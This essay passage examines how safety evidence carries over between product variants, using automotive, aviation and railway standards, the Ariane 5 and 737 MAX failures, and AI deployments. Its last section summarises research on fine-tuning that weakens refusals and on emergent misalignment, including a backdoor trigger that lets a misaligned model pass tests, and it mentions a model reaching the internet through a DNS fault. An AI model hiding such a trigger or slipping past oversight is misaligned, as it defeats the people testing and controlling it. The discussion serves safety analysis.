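The software around an AI model is much more like the pump. Routing rules determine which classifiers run on a request and which model answers if one of them flags it. Permissions determine which tools the model can use, which files it can open and which networks it can reach. A developer could describe all this as states and transitions, with labels such as "only in the trusted-access programme" or "only with the code tool".

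A lifted query could then list every route from the model to the internet, together with the deployments in which it exists. A lifted model checker could test rules such as these in every permitted deployment:

- No request reaches the model until it has passed through all the classifiers that the deployment requires.
- No internal deployment uses tools while monitoring is off.
- No tool call begins after a stop order has taken effect.

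These rules concern ordinary software, so a program can check them without understanding the model's answers. Unusual combinations also tend to break rules of this kind. For example, a developer might add a separate route for verified biologists and forget to connect it to the cyber classifier. Testing only the public version would miss the mistake, but a lifted checker would find it if the formal model included that route. After a change to the routing, the developer could use the reuse, recheck and revise marks to decide which deployments to examine again.

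A proof that requests are routed through a classifier leaves open the harder question of how well the classifier works, since a request can still fool it. The developer would have to support that part of the argument with test results, labeled with each version of the classifier and the model that the tests covered.

The formal model must also match the running system. A check of OpenAI's intended network design would have missed the DNS fault that let an AI model reach the internet in September. The engineers could have found the fault only if they had built the formal model from the configuration in use, in enough detail to include DNS.

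## What do car, aircraft and railway standards allow a manufacturer to reuse?

A manufacturer that builds its safety case from modules, contracts or lifted analyses still has to persuade somebody to accept it. The rules for cars, aircraft and railways all allow a manufacturer to reuse evidence about a part, but somebody has to show that the part suits each new product it goes into. The sectors differ in who checks this and in whether a regulator will approve a part separately from the product.

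### Cars: parts built on assumptions

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The first edition came out in 2011 and the second replaced it in 2018. Manufacturers and suppliers arrange most of the checks themselves. Even for the most demanding integrity level, D, the assessor may work for the same company, as long as they are independent of the department that developed the product.

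Engineers normally begin with an *item*, a system that performs a function of the whole vehicle. They identify the hazards of that function and use them to set requirements for each part. A supplier that sells one part to several carmakers can't begin there because it doesn't know the vehicle. It can instead develop the part as a *safety element out of context*, based on written assumptions about the vehicle, including the safety requirements the part will have to meet. The carmaker must later confirm these assumptions for the real vehicle. If one is false, engineers have to work out what the difference affects and may have to change the part or the vehicle.

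The standard gives little guidance on how to do this systematically. Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues try to fill this gap in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*. They return to the component that moves a wheel loader's arm to a set position. They developed it out of context and then put it into two loaders from the same product line. Wheel loaders are construction machines, but the researchers expected ISO 26262 to apply to them soon.

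The researchers assumed that the component could contribute to two hazards. The arm might move when it shouldn't, or a hydraulic leak might spray a flammable mist onto a hot surface. They derived six safety requirements from these hazards and wrote six contracts to meet them. The two loaders needed different things from the same component:

| | Large loader | Small loader |
|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Closed construction sites | Often in public places |
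| Time to raise a full load | About 10 seconds | About 5 seconds |
| Speed above which the component switches off | 20 km/h | 10 km/h |
| Permitted timer setting | 10 to 12 seconds | 5 to 6 seconds |
| Accuracy of the stopping position | Not a safety requirement | Within 0.04 radians |

The timer detects leaks. If the arm takes much longer than it should, oil may be escaping, so the component stops. The contract permits any setting from 1 to 1.2 times the time the arm needs to raise a full load. If an engineer copied the large loader's setting to the small one, a leak could continue for about twice as long before the component reacted. The small loader would then be less safe, even though its software was exactly what the supplier had tested.

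Accuracy matters on the small loader because it does more precise work near the public. The angle sensor may be wrong by 0.02 radians, the arm's movement by 0.01 and the component's own command by 0.01, which add up to the full allowance of 0.04. To meet the contract's assumptions, the small loader needed a better sensor and a code that detects corruption of the stored position. The supplier's evidence about accuracy was therefore reusable only after this work on the loader.

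Nobody ensured that the large loader's sensor and arm were this accurate. Šljivo and colleagues dropped the requirement because an imprecise stop isn't dangerous on that machine. They also left the time limit out of the large loader's argument, without giving a specific reason. A leak could start a fire on either machine, so an assessor would be right to ask why they left it out.

A machine's hazards can change with how it is used. In *Graphical Approach for Modeling of Safety and Variability in Product Lines*, Salikiryaki, Petrova and Baumgart describe an electronic steering system for a wheel loader. They rate unintended steering at criticality level 3 when the loader is handling pallets but at level 2 when carrying loose material.

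A later design can also remove something that the old safety argument relied on. In *Variability Management in Product Lines of Safety Critical Embedded Systems*, Baumgart, Zhang and colleagues give the example of joystick steering in a machine that also has a mechanical steering wheel. If the next generation has no steering wheel, rebooting the controller is no longer a safe response to a fault, so engineers can't reuse the joystick system and its safety argument unchanged.

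### Settings and service records

ISO 26262 distinguishes two kinds of setting. *Configuration data* controls how engineers build the software, such as which optional functions they include. *Calibration data* contains the values they set after the build, such as the loader's speed limit and timer. Engineers must specify the permitted values of both kinds and any dependencies between them. The data also takes on the integrity level of the software that uses it, so the standard treats a mistake in a safety-related setting as seriously as a mistake in the program.

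Engineers can verify configurable software in two ways. They can verify the program over a whole range of settings and then check that each product's settings fall within that range, or they can check the settings and test the configured program for each product. Verifying the whole range is better for a large family, because each new product needs only a short check. But engineers must know how the program behaves throughout the range. This is realistic for a timer, since a slightly longer setting has a predictable effect.

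A manufacturer can also use a part's service record in place of some of the usual development evidence. To make this *proven-in-use* argument, it must show that the part is identical or nearly identical to the one already in service, and that the conditions of use are comparable. It also needs a reliable way to learn about failures.

The amount of service required is large. At level D, the manufacturer has to show with 70% confidence that potentially dangerous incidents occur less than once in a billion hours. If a part had exactly that incident rate, the probability of seeing no incidents in T hours would be e^(−T/10⁹). Setting this probability to 0.3 gives

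T = −ln(0.3) × 10⁹ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁹ hours

So the manufacturer needs 1.2 billion hours without an incident. A million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would take three years to reach that total.

A chatbot with ten million people using it at any moment would take only five days. But this would be weak evidence, because a person who gets help with an attack is unlikely to report it. The calculation also assumes a constant incident rate, but attackers can quickly raise the rate by changing their methods.

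### Aircraft: approval in steps

Aircraft regulators take a much more direct part in the checks. For integrated modular avionics, the shared aircraft computers for which Kelly designed his modular safety cases, they accept a guidance document called DO-297. RTCA, an American body that develops aviation standards, published it in 2005, and its European equivalent is called ED-124. It divides the work into six tasks, which EASA's *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018) interprets for European manufacturers. (EASA is the European Union's aviation safety regulator.)

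| Task | What the engineers have to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Module or platform | Develop the shared computing resources and document them for users |
| 2. Application | Show that each program keeps to the platform's conditions of use |
| 3. System | Show that all the programs together keep to those conditions, and that the settings are right |
| 4. Aircraft | Integrate the system into the aircraft |
| 5. Change | Work out what a change affects and repeat the necessary checks |
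| 6. Reuse | Show that an existing part is suitable for the new project |

EASA calls the conditions of use the *usage domain*, and defines it as an exhaustive list of conditions, such as settings and usage rules, that a user must respect for the module to perform as its manufacturer guarantees. The usage domain is the assumption half of an assume-guarantee contract. It also covers physical conditions such as heat and vibration. Engineers testing a module that will share a cabinet with others should consider every possible arrangement of the cabinet.

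The most useful property for reuse is *composability*. A system is composable if adding a new application doesn't invalidate anything engineers have verified about the installed applications. They can then test the new application without retesting all the others. Composability depends largely on partitioning, which has to keep applications isolated from each other even when hardware fails or a program contains an error.

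### The FAA's acceptance letter

Suppose a company sells an operating system for aircraft computers. Before 2004, it had no standard way to carry the approval of its data from one customer's project to another's. It could submit everything again, or trace its evidence back through the earlier approval and justify its use in the new one. Under the FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), a circular also known as AC 20-148, the company can instead obtain a letter of acceptance. The procedure is voluntary and works roughly like this:

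1. The company declares that it is developing the component for reuse. For each objective of the aviation software standard, it states whether it claims full, partial or no credit, what it assumes and what work it leaves to the customer.
2. A customer uses the component in a real project, and the FAA approves the resulting product or equipment.
3. The FAA writes the letter. It identifies the exact versions of the component's documents and sets out the assumptions, limitations and known problems.
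4. The next customer shows that the assumptions hold in its own system and completes the unfinished objectives. It also has to check matters such as timing and memory use on its own computer.

If a reusable software component is unchanged and nobody raises a new concern, the FAA doesn't need to review its data again. But the FAA says that acceptance in one project isn't approval in any other, and that a reusable component is unlikely to satisfy every objective alone. The first customer will probably spend more than it would on ordinary software, while later customers should spend less.

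The letter stops applying as soon as anybody changes the component. The company and its customers must then analyse the effects of the change, repeat the affected checks and have the component accepted again as part of a project. The FAA's examples of potentially harmful changes include those that leave less than 5% of memory or less than 10% of processing time spare.

Reuse also spreads defects, so the company has to keep a list of everyone who uses its component and agree with them on how to share reports of problems in service. If a regulator issues an airworthiness directive (a mandatory order to correct an unsafe condition) against one system containing the component, the component may lose its reusable status everywhere.

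A supplier may not want its customers to see its source code. The FAA permits an escrow arrangement, in which the supplier withholds some data from the customer but the regulator can still inspect it. This would be a useful precedent for AI companies, which have good reasons not to give customers their model weights.

European manufacturers can't use acceptance letters. EASA says the concept is "not feasible" in its system, where it certifies aircraft types, changes to them, or equipment that has its own authorisation. Engineers can still reuse evidence from an earlier aircraft, but the new aircraft's manufacturer takes full responsibility for it. Only an equipment authorisation gives formal credit for a part.

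An authorisation for a computing platform gives credit for task 1. One that also covers the platform's applications can give credit for tasks 2 and 3 as well. A manufacturer that later adds an application has to do the work for that application and for anything the application affects. EASA warns that an authorisation doesn't by itself show that the platform is technically adequate for the manufacturer's system.

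The American rules on modular avionics may be moving in the same direction. The FAA's 2013 circular on the subject has a chapter on obtaining acceptance letters for components. The FAA's draft replacement, *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, sets out the same three routes to credit as EASA's guidance, none of which uses a letter: evidence from earlier steps of the same project, evidence from other projects, and equipment authorisations.

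The FAA still lists its separate circular on reusable software as active. The circular uses the objectives of DO-178B, the 1992 software standard, although RTCA published a successor, DO-178C, in 2011. A company that wants a letter today should therefore agree early with the FAA on which objectives it has to meet.

### Settings and unused functions in aircraft software

DO-178C includes rules for software that behaves differently in different aircraft. A *parameter data item* is a set of values that changes what a program does without changing the program itself. EASA wants manufacturers to treat such data like any other part of the software and assign it the same level as the component that uses it.

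Engineers may verify a file of these values separately from the program only if they have shown that the program correctly handles every file that follows the specified structure and limits. They must also be able to verify all the behaviour that the file's contents can produce.

An AI model's weights fail the condition about behaviour, because nobody can verify everything that a given set of weights might make the model do. They do resemble a parameter file in form, since a fairly short program reads billions of numbers and calculates an answer. A classifier's threshold, the score above which it blocks a request, fits much better, because the developer can work out the results for any threshold in a chosen range from one set of stored test scores.

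*Deactivated code* is code that designers deliberately include but that some configurations never run. For example, an engine controller might contain software for a health-monitoring unit that a particular aircraft doesn't have. The manufacturer may leave the code in place if it can show that nothing will activate it by accident. The FAA considers deactivated code a common issue with reusable components, because the first customer often uses functions that later customers don't need.

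Hacking ability in the public version of an AI model is a little like deactivated code in aircraft software, because vetted customers use the ability but the public isn't supposed to. An avionics engineer knows which lines are inactive and what would activate them, but an AI developer can't locate the hacking ability in the weights. Some members of the public are also trying to activate it.

### Railways: conditions passed from one safety case to the next

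The railway rules look the most like a product-line safety case. EN 50129 is the European standard for safety-related electronic signalling systems, and its 2018 edition replaced one from 2003. Under this standard, a safety case can be written at three levels:

- A **generic product** is a device that many kinds of system can use. An example is an axle counter, which counts wheels in and out of a section of track to determine whether a train is still there.
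- A **generic application** is a type of system for a class of uses, such as a signalling system designed around one country's operating rules.
- A **specific application** is one particular installation, such as the signalling at a single station.

The manufacturer of an axle counter can write one safety case for it and use that safety case in dozens of signalling systems. A station that installs the axle counter still needs its own safety case, which covers the physical installation and the design for the station's particular tracks and signals. An independent assessor examines a safety case before the railway's safety authority decides whether to accept it. If the authority has already accepted the axle counter, the station's engineers can rely on that acceptance without repeating the tests that supported it.

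The designers of a signalling system can rely on a product's safety case only if the product's *safety-related application conditions* are met. These are the requirements that the safety case places on whoever uses the product. For example, an axle counter's safety case might require staff to check that the track is empty before anyone resets the counter. The designers can't guarantee what staff will do at every station, so they pass the condition on to the station's engineers, who might meet it with an operating rule and training.

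At each level, the engineers must either show that they have met a condition or include it among the conditions of their own safety case. The bookkeeping is simple:

conditions passed on = conditions received − conditions met + new conditions

If the axle counter comes with 20 conditions, and the designers of the signalling system meet 12 and add 5 of their own, the station's designers receive 13. They pass any they can't meet to the people who run and maintain the railway.

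The advantage of this scheme is that someone is always responsible for an unmet assumption. Its weakness is that every level can make its own work easier by passing conditions down. A station that inherits hundreds of conditions may meet many of them with only an instruction in a manual. An assessor therefore has to ask whether the people at the lowest level can do what the safety cases above them require.

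An AI developer could use the same three levels. The model would be the generic product, a coding assistant built on it would be a generic application, and the assistant installed at one bank would be a specific application. A condition such as "staff must review code before it runs on live systems" could pass from the model's safety case to the bank, which is the only party that can meet it.

### Could an AI model served over a network qualify?

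In all three sectors, a manufacturer can reuse evidence about a part only if the evidence belongs to an identified version of that part, the developer has written down its assumptions, and whoever builds the larger system shows that those assumptions hold. Most AI customers, however, send requests over a network to a service that the provider can change, and don't receive a copy of the model.

An aircraft manufacturer holds the software and can check its part number, but the customer of an AI service sees only the answers, which makes it difficult to identify the version. The provider could change the classifiers, the hidden instructions or the fallback model and keep the same product name. Anthropic, for example, replaced one of Fable 5's safeguards after publishing the system card. Under the FAA's procedure, a manufacturer can no longer use a component's acceptance letter once the component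 changes, even if the change is an improvement.

A provider could offer a dated version of its model and promise not to change it. The promise would have to cover the safeguards as well as the weights, because customers rely on both. But freezing the safeguards would also preserve their flaws, and if somebody publishes a jailbreak, the provider ought to fix it for everyone within hours and can't wait for each customer to repeat its tests. Aviation's arrangements for coordinating changes suit software that rarely changes and that few attackers can reach.

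A better compromise may be to borrow the idea of verifying a range. The provider could promise that any update will stay within stated limits, and customers could build their safety cases on those limits. The limits would have to cover changes in both directions, because a stricter classifier makes a public chatbot safer but could stop a hospital's security team from getting help during an attack. The provider would also need tests that show whether each update stays within the limits, which is easier for a classifier than for new weights.

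Customers who download a model's weights don't have this problem, because the file stays the same until they replace it and they can confirm it is the version the developer tested. But they don't automatically get the safeguards that run on the developer's servers, so they have to supply and test their own.

Providers could meet the requirement to write down assumptions much more easily. System cards already contain much of the material, though in the cards for Fable and Mythos it can be hard to tell which configuration a result covers. A table like the FAA's would help, with the provider stating for each safety claim how much it had shown, what it had assumed and what it had left to the customer. The provider couldn't honestly call the list exhaustive, as EASA requires for a usage domain, because nobody knows all the conditions that affect how a large model behaves.

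Customers can meet some of the assumptions themselves. A bank, for example, can control which tools the model may use, who has access and whether a person reviews its work. But it can't confirm that the provider kept the same classifier running last night, so it would have to take the provider's word or rely on an outside body with access to the provider's records.

These standards fit better inside the company that develops the model. Anthropic and OpenAI know which weights and safeguards each of their own deployments uses, and they decide when to change them. The FAA allows one company to act as component developer, integrator and applicant, so an AI developer could treat each set of weights as a component and each deployment as a separate integration. The developer would record the assumptions behind every test of the weights, and each deployment team would have to show that those assumptions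 held for its deployment. In aviation, though, a regulator reviews that work before the aircraft enters service.

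## What has gone wrong when an approval was carried over to a new variant?

On the first Ariane 5 rocket, nobody checked whether reused software suited the new flight path. Boeing and the FAA followed the procedure for modified aircraft with the 737 MAX, but it didn't require them to analyse every interaction within the aircraft.

### Ariane 5: a number that grew too large

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 veered off course about 30 seconds after lift-off, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement for the main computer. The project had taken this system, including its software, almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

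Part of the software aligned the system's sensors while the rocket stood on the launch pad. It served no purpose in flight, but it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because of a requirement for earlier Ariane rockets. The designers of those rockets wanted the crew to be able to restart quickly if a countdown stopped in its last few seconds. A fresh alignment would take at least 45 minutes, and the crew might miss a short launch window. Launch crews used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the project kept it so that the software would match that of the earlier rockets. The Board presumes that the engineers thought it unwise to change a program that worked well.

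The alignment program calculated a number, the horizontal bias, that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It then converted this number to a 16-bit integer, which would fail if the number exceeded 32,767. The engineers had found seven variables that could cause such a failure, but they protected only four to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that these were either physically limited or had a large safety margin.

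In the language of contracts, the system guaranteed correct flight data on the assumption that

−32,768 ≤ horizontal bias ≤ 32,767

for as long as the alignment ran. This was true of Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 accelerated harder and followed a different path, so its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast. When the number exceeded the limit, the backup unit shut down, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later because it was running the same software. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened. The alignment program would have stopped by itself about ten seconds later.

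The Board found no justification in the source code for leaving the three variables unprotected. The project's partners had agreed on the decision, but there was so much documentation that outside reviewers were unlikely to find the assumption behind it. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's specification, so the supplier never tested the equipment with it, although it did test rigorously against heat, vibration and other environmental conditions.

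The project could also have caught the fault in its simulations of the complete flight. Engineers planned to connect the real inertial systems to these simulations, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead. They considered the real systems fully qualified already and doubted that they could generate sufficiently precise test signals. The Board accepts these arguments as technically valid, but it thinks the engineers took a risk in relying on the equipment's own qualification and its record on Ariane 4. The equipment tests did not include the trajectory, so no test ran the real systems on it.

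According to the Board, a ground test that fed simulated Ariane 5 flight signals into the real system would have exposed the fault. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the software with data from the actual flight. An engineer might have found the fault with less work by comparing the software's operating limits with the planned trajectory, but the specification did not state those limits. The Board wants it to be mandatory to state them for every device that a mission depends on.

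### Boeing 737 MAX: new software, old sensor

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. In March 2017 it approved the MAX, the fourth generation, as an amendment to the existing type certificate. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer only has to reassess the changed parts of an aircraft and any areas affected by the changes. After two MAX aircraft crashed, the FAA asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The team, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

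Without extra software, the MAX might not have met the handling rules for tight turns at high speed. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS responds to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing's engineers didn't regard MCAS as new, partly because the company already had a version on a military tanker.

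During flight tests, Boeing found that the MAX also handled unacceptably when it approached a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to cover low speeds as well. It also increased how far MCAS could move the stabilizer, to a maximum of 2.5 degrees, according to the crash investigation's conclusions quoted by AirInsight. The safety analysis did not keep up with these changes:

| Version of the MCAS requirements | Content | Documented safety analysis |
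|---|---|---|
| Revision C | High-speed values only | Yes |
| Revision D | Low-speed values added | None found |
| Revision E | Version on the certified aircraft | None found |

Boeing believed that high speed was the critical case and saw no need to revise the analysis. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that Boeing also failed to send certification documents to the FAA about the changes to MCAS, including the large increase in its power to lower the nose. According to Courthouse News, FAA employees involved in the flight tests knew about the revision, but the certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training told the Inspector General that they didn't.

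MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, although every MAX has two, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020). The sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and none of the changes affected how they worked, so they fell outside the scope of the Changed Product Rule. But a false reading was now more dangerous, because it could cause MCAS to push the nose down.

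On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on a Lion Air MAX was wrong by about 21 degrees. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019 after a similar failure. The two accidents killed 346 people. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault and stopped MCAS by switching off the electric stabilizer trim. This showed that pilots could save the aircraft, but Boeing couldn't count on every crew to do it.

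Boeing did count on it, however. It assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would move

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

which Boeing thought pilots could easily correct. At the same rate, MCAS would reach its 2.5-degree limit in just over nine seconds. Boeing also assumed that pilots would undo each movement before the next, which made repeated activations no worse than one.

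The four-second figure came from guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support it, and the reaction-time part of the figure dated back decades, to when crews constantly watched the autopilot. Boeing also carried over assumptions from earlier aircraft about how pilots would respond to a false angle-of-attack reading. Nobody formally validated those assumptions for an aircraft in which the same fault could set off several warnings and activate MCAS at once.

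Boeing did analyse sensor failures for the whole aircraft, but only what it considered the worst case, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives a false reading. It had already classed this case as catastrophic, so it didn't update the analysis when it added MCAS. But a less extreme failure can pose a greater risk if it happens more often, and with MCAS, one sensor failure could be enough to bring down the aircraft. If each sensor independently failed once in 100,000 flight hours (an invented figure), both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours.

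A better check would have put ordinary airline pilots in a simulator with the final version of MCAS, given them a false reading from one sensor without warning them beforehand, and reproduced all the alarms. This would probably have revealed the danger, although the simulator would also have needed realistic controls. The review team noticed that the manual trim wheel in Boeing's engineering simulator didn't reproduce the forces pilots would feel in the aircraft.

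### Why the approval process missed it

Boeing presented each change to the FAA separately, along with the areas it affected. Many of the documents were revisions of those for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered among them. FAA staff would have struggled to tell from these documents which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer. The FAA had also delegated the review of MCAS-related safety documents to a unit of about 1,500 people within Boeing, overseen by an FAA office of 45.

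The Joint Authorities Technical Review concludes that the Changed Product Rule was "effective for addressing discrete changes" but inadequate for human factors, cumulative effects and interactions between systems. Its members recommend that regulators treat the whole aircraft as affected by a change until the manufacturer shows otherwise. They also want manufacturers to examine "areas affecting a change", which would have included the sensor.

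Boeing deserves some of the blame, along with the rule. In the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the committee's majority staff blame faulty technical assumptions, a lack of transparency at Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The Inspector General's later report puts more weight on the rules. According to HSToday, it found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that limits in FAA guidance had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. These explanations are compatible. A company could also have put MCAS with a single sensor on an entirely new aircraft, but it would then have had to assess the sensor too.

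In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. The Act also required the FAA to re-examine the assumptions behind amended type certificates. The FAA (2022) lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of MCAS's control over the stabilizer as separate safety issues in its review of the MAX.

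### An unchecked assumption and a missing interaction

The Ariane 5 engineers reused a module that relied on an assumption that was no longer true. Contracts and the railway industry's application conditions are designed to catch this, but they work only if somebody has written the assumption down.

On the 737 MAX, the main problem was an interaction that no module's argument covered. The sensor was no less reliable than before, and the review team had no concerns about the normal operation of MCAS at high speed. Engineers could have written a sound argument for each and still missed what a false sensor reading would do to an aircraft with MCAS and a surprised crew. Finding that danger required starting from the whole aircraft and tracing a failure's effects through every system, including the unchanged ones.

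Contracts could have helped with part of this. If the MCAS module's contract had listed a correct angle-of-attack reading as an assumption, engineers would have had to check whether one sensor was reliable enough to provide it. But it is hard to write a contract for how pilots will behave when several alarms go off at once.

Both accidents fit more than one description. Ariane 5 also had a bad interaction between components, because an inertial unit sent diagnostic data that the main computer read as flight data. Using two identical inertial units protected well against random hardware faults but not against a mistake in their shared software. Boeing relied on an old assumption about pilots that it should have rechecked.

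An AI developer could repeat Boeing's mistake if it gave a tested model a tool for running code but reviewed only the tool. An error that previously produced a bad answer could then delete a customer's files.

### The case for keeping old designs

Reuse also carries forward designs that have worked for years. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's chairman says the FAA's certification process played a major role in an exemplary safety record. Over five years, the world averaged one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and only one airline passenger had died in an accident in the United States in more than ten years. These figures cover new and modified aircraft together, so they don't show that reuse is safer, but they make it hard to argue that reuse is generally reckless.

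New designs can fail too. The FAA grounded the all-new Boeing 787 in January 2013 after batteries overheated on two of the planes. Ariane 4's inertial software had flown without this failure, and a rewritten version might have contained different mistakes. A simpler option than rewriting it was to switch off the alignment function immediately after lift-off, which was the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's first recommendation.

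A familiar design can also help its users. Boeing argued against some newer requirements for the MAX partly because differences from the previous 737 might confuse pilots. This concern is sensible for pilots who have flown the previous 737, but some MAX pilots had not. Air Canada's first 737s were MAXes, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had never flown the older model.

Neither inquiry recommended that engineers stop reusing earlier work. The Ariane board asked them to identify the hidden assumptions in their software and check those assumptions against the limits of the equipment. The 737 reviewers wanted the depth of each assessment to depend on how much a change affects the whole aircraft. This would reduce the work needed for small changes, but it is hard to do because engineers may not know how much a change matters until they have assessed it. Boeing's engineers had already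 used MCAS on another aircraft, and they saw it as a minor addition.

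## Does safety evidence survive a change of fine-tuning, safeguards or tools?

Unlike Boeing's engineers, who could at least list the parts of the 737 they had changed, a developer that fine-tunes a model can't list the changes in its behaviour. It has to find out by experiment which of its old test results still hold. Researchers have published such experiments on fine-tuning since 2023, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra contains some on safeguards. Controlled experiments on tools are less common, but several incidents in 2026 showed what can happen when a model has access to more than its testers expected.

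### Fine-tuning on harmless data

A customer with good intentions can invalidate a developer's evidence about refusals by fine-tuning the model. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests and helpful answers, and then sent them harmful requests. The share that got a fully harmful answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data weakened refusals much more.

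Those models are now old, but the problem remains. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports fine-tuning two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. Both models became substantially less safe, though less so than after training on harmful data.

The usual training objective helps to explain why maths lessons can weaken refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) sets it out as

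L = −average of log P(answer | request)

where the average runs over the customer's examples. Training lowers L by making the example answers more likely. If the examples contain no harmful requests and no refusals, nothing in the formula penalises a change that improves the model's maths and also makes it refuse less. The customer won't notice either, unless somebody tests for it.

The same paper proposes that refusals depend on a routing mechanism, which harmless fine-tuning disrupts. On this view, alignment is both fragile and recoverable because it depends on routing that is easy to change. If so, developers should find it easier to repair the routing than to teach the model safe behaviour again.

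*RefusalGuard* is a preventive method that tries to preserve the internal structure that produces refusals while the rest of the model adapts to the new task. In the maths experiment, it kept the models much safer than ordinary LoRA did, and their maths scores remained competitive. A developer that offers fine-tuning could build in such a method for every customer, but would still need to test the resulting models. Success with two small models and one maths dataset doesn't establish that the method works on a frontier model fine-tuned on a law firm's letters.

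### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also cause failures that are harder to predict than weaker refusals, which developers know to look for. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. When they then asked the models open questions unrelated to code, some of the answers recommended crimes or said that AI should rule over humans.

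The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the model. On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave them about 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o almost never did. The rate was around 5% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model, and Betley and colleagues later reported about 50% for GPT-4.1. A developer therefore can't assume that a rate measured on one model will hold for the next.

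Two of their control experiments matter for anyone who hopes to screen customers' data instead of testing the resulting models. In one, the user asked for insecure code for a security class, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared, although the code was just as flawed. A reviewer who looked only at the code could not have told the two datasets apart. In the other, the examples contained flawed code only when a trigger appeared in the request. The resulting model gave misaligned answers almost only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have passed the model.

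None of these studies measures how often ordinary customers' fine-tuning weakens a model's safety. To find out, a developer would have to draw a random sample of its customers' fine-tuned models and run the same safety tests on each, before and after fine-tuning. Until a developer does this, the claim that its customers' data is harmless is a poor reason to reuse the results of a refusal test.

### What fine-tuning leaves alone

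Evidence about what a model can do may last longer than evidence about what it refuses to do. For some biology tests, OpenAI gives separate scores for GPT-6 Astra and for a helpful-only version, which has different weights and doesn't refuse dangerous requests.

| Test | Astra | Helpful-only version | Threshold for concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
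| Entry of bat coronaviruses into mammalian cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The scores differ slightly, in both directions, but the verdict is the same each time. This is weak but useful evidence that refusal training doesn't much affect the underlying ability. It is weaker evidence about the effect of fine-tuning on a new subject, because neither version had extra training in biology.

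Fine-tuning on a customer's data can also give a model knowledge that the developer left out. Developers can make a biological model safer by removing dangerous material from its training data. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed this safeguard in open-weight protein models and, in a summary dated 26 October 2026, called it effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". A safety argument that relies on a model lacking dangerous knowledge should therefore apply only until someone else can fine-tune the model.

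### Tests with and without the classifiers

A change of safeguards leaves the weights alone, which makes reuse look easy. The difficulty is that a test of the protected product and a test of the bare model measure different quantities. Suppose the model answers a harmful request with probability m, and a classifier lets a harmful answer through with probability s. The user then gets a harmful answer with probability

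m × s

A test without the classifier measures m, the share of harmful requests the model answers. An end-to-end test of the product measures m × s, where s is the share of those the classifier lets through, so different pairs of m and s can give the same result. A product that fails on 0.1% of harmful requests might have a model that answers half of them and a classifier that lets through one in 500, or a model that answers one in 1,000 and a classifier that does nothing. Switching off the classifier would raise the failure rate to 50% in the first case and leave it at 0.1% in the second.

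A comparison published by OpenAI shows how large the difference can be. OpenAI gave two models the same cybersecurity tasks under standard safeguards and under Daybreak Blue, its less restricted arrangement for vetted defenders. The figures are the share of tasks each model completed.

| Task | Sol, standard | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
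| Simulated attacks for security testing | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Nobody could have predicted the 92% completion rate under Daybreak Blue from the 2.4% rate under standard safeguards. The models' ranking also changes, with GPT-5.6 Sol completing slightly more of these tasks than Astra under standard safeguards but fewer under Daybreak Blue. A developer that used the public product's results to choose a model for its vetted customers would underestimate both models and would probably conclude that Astra is the less capable attacker.

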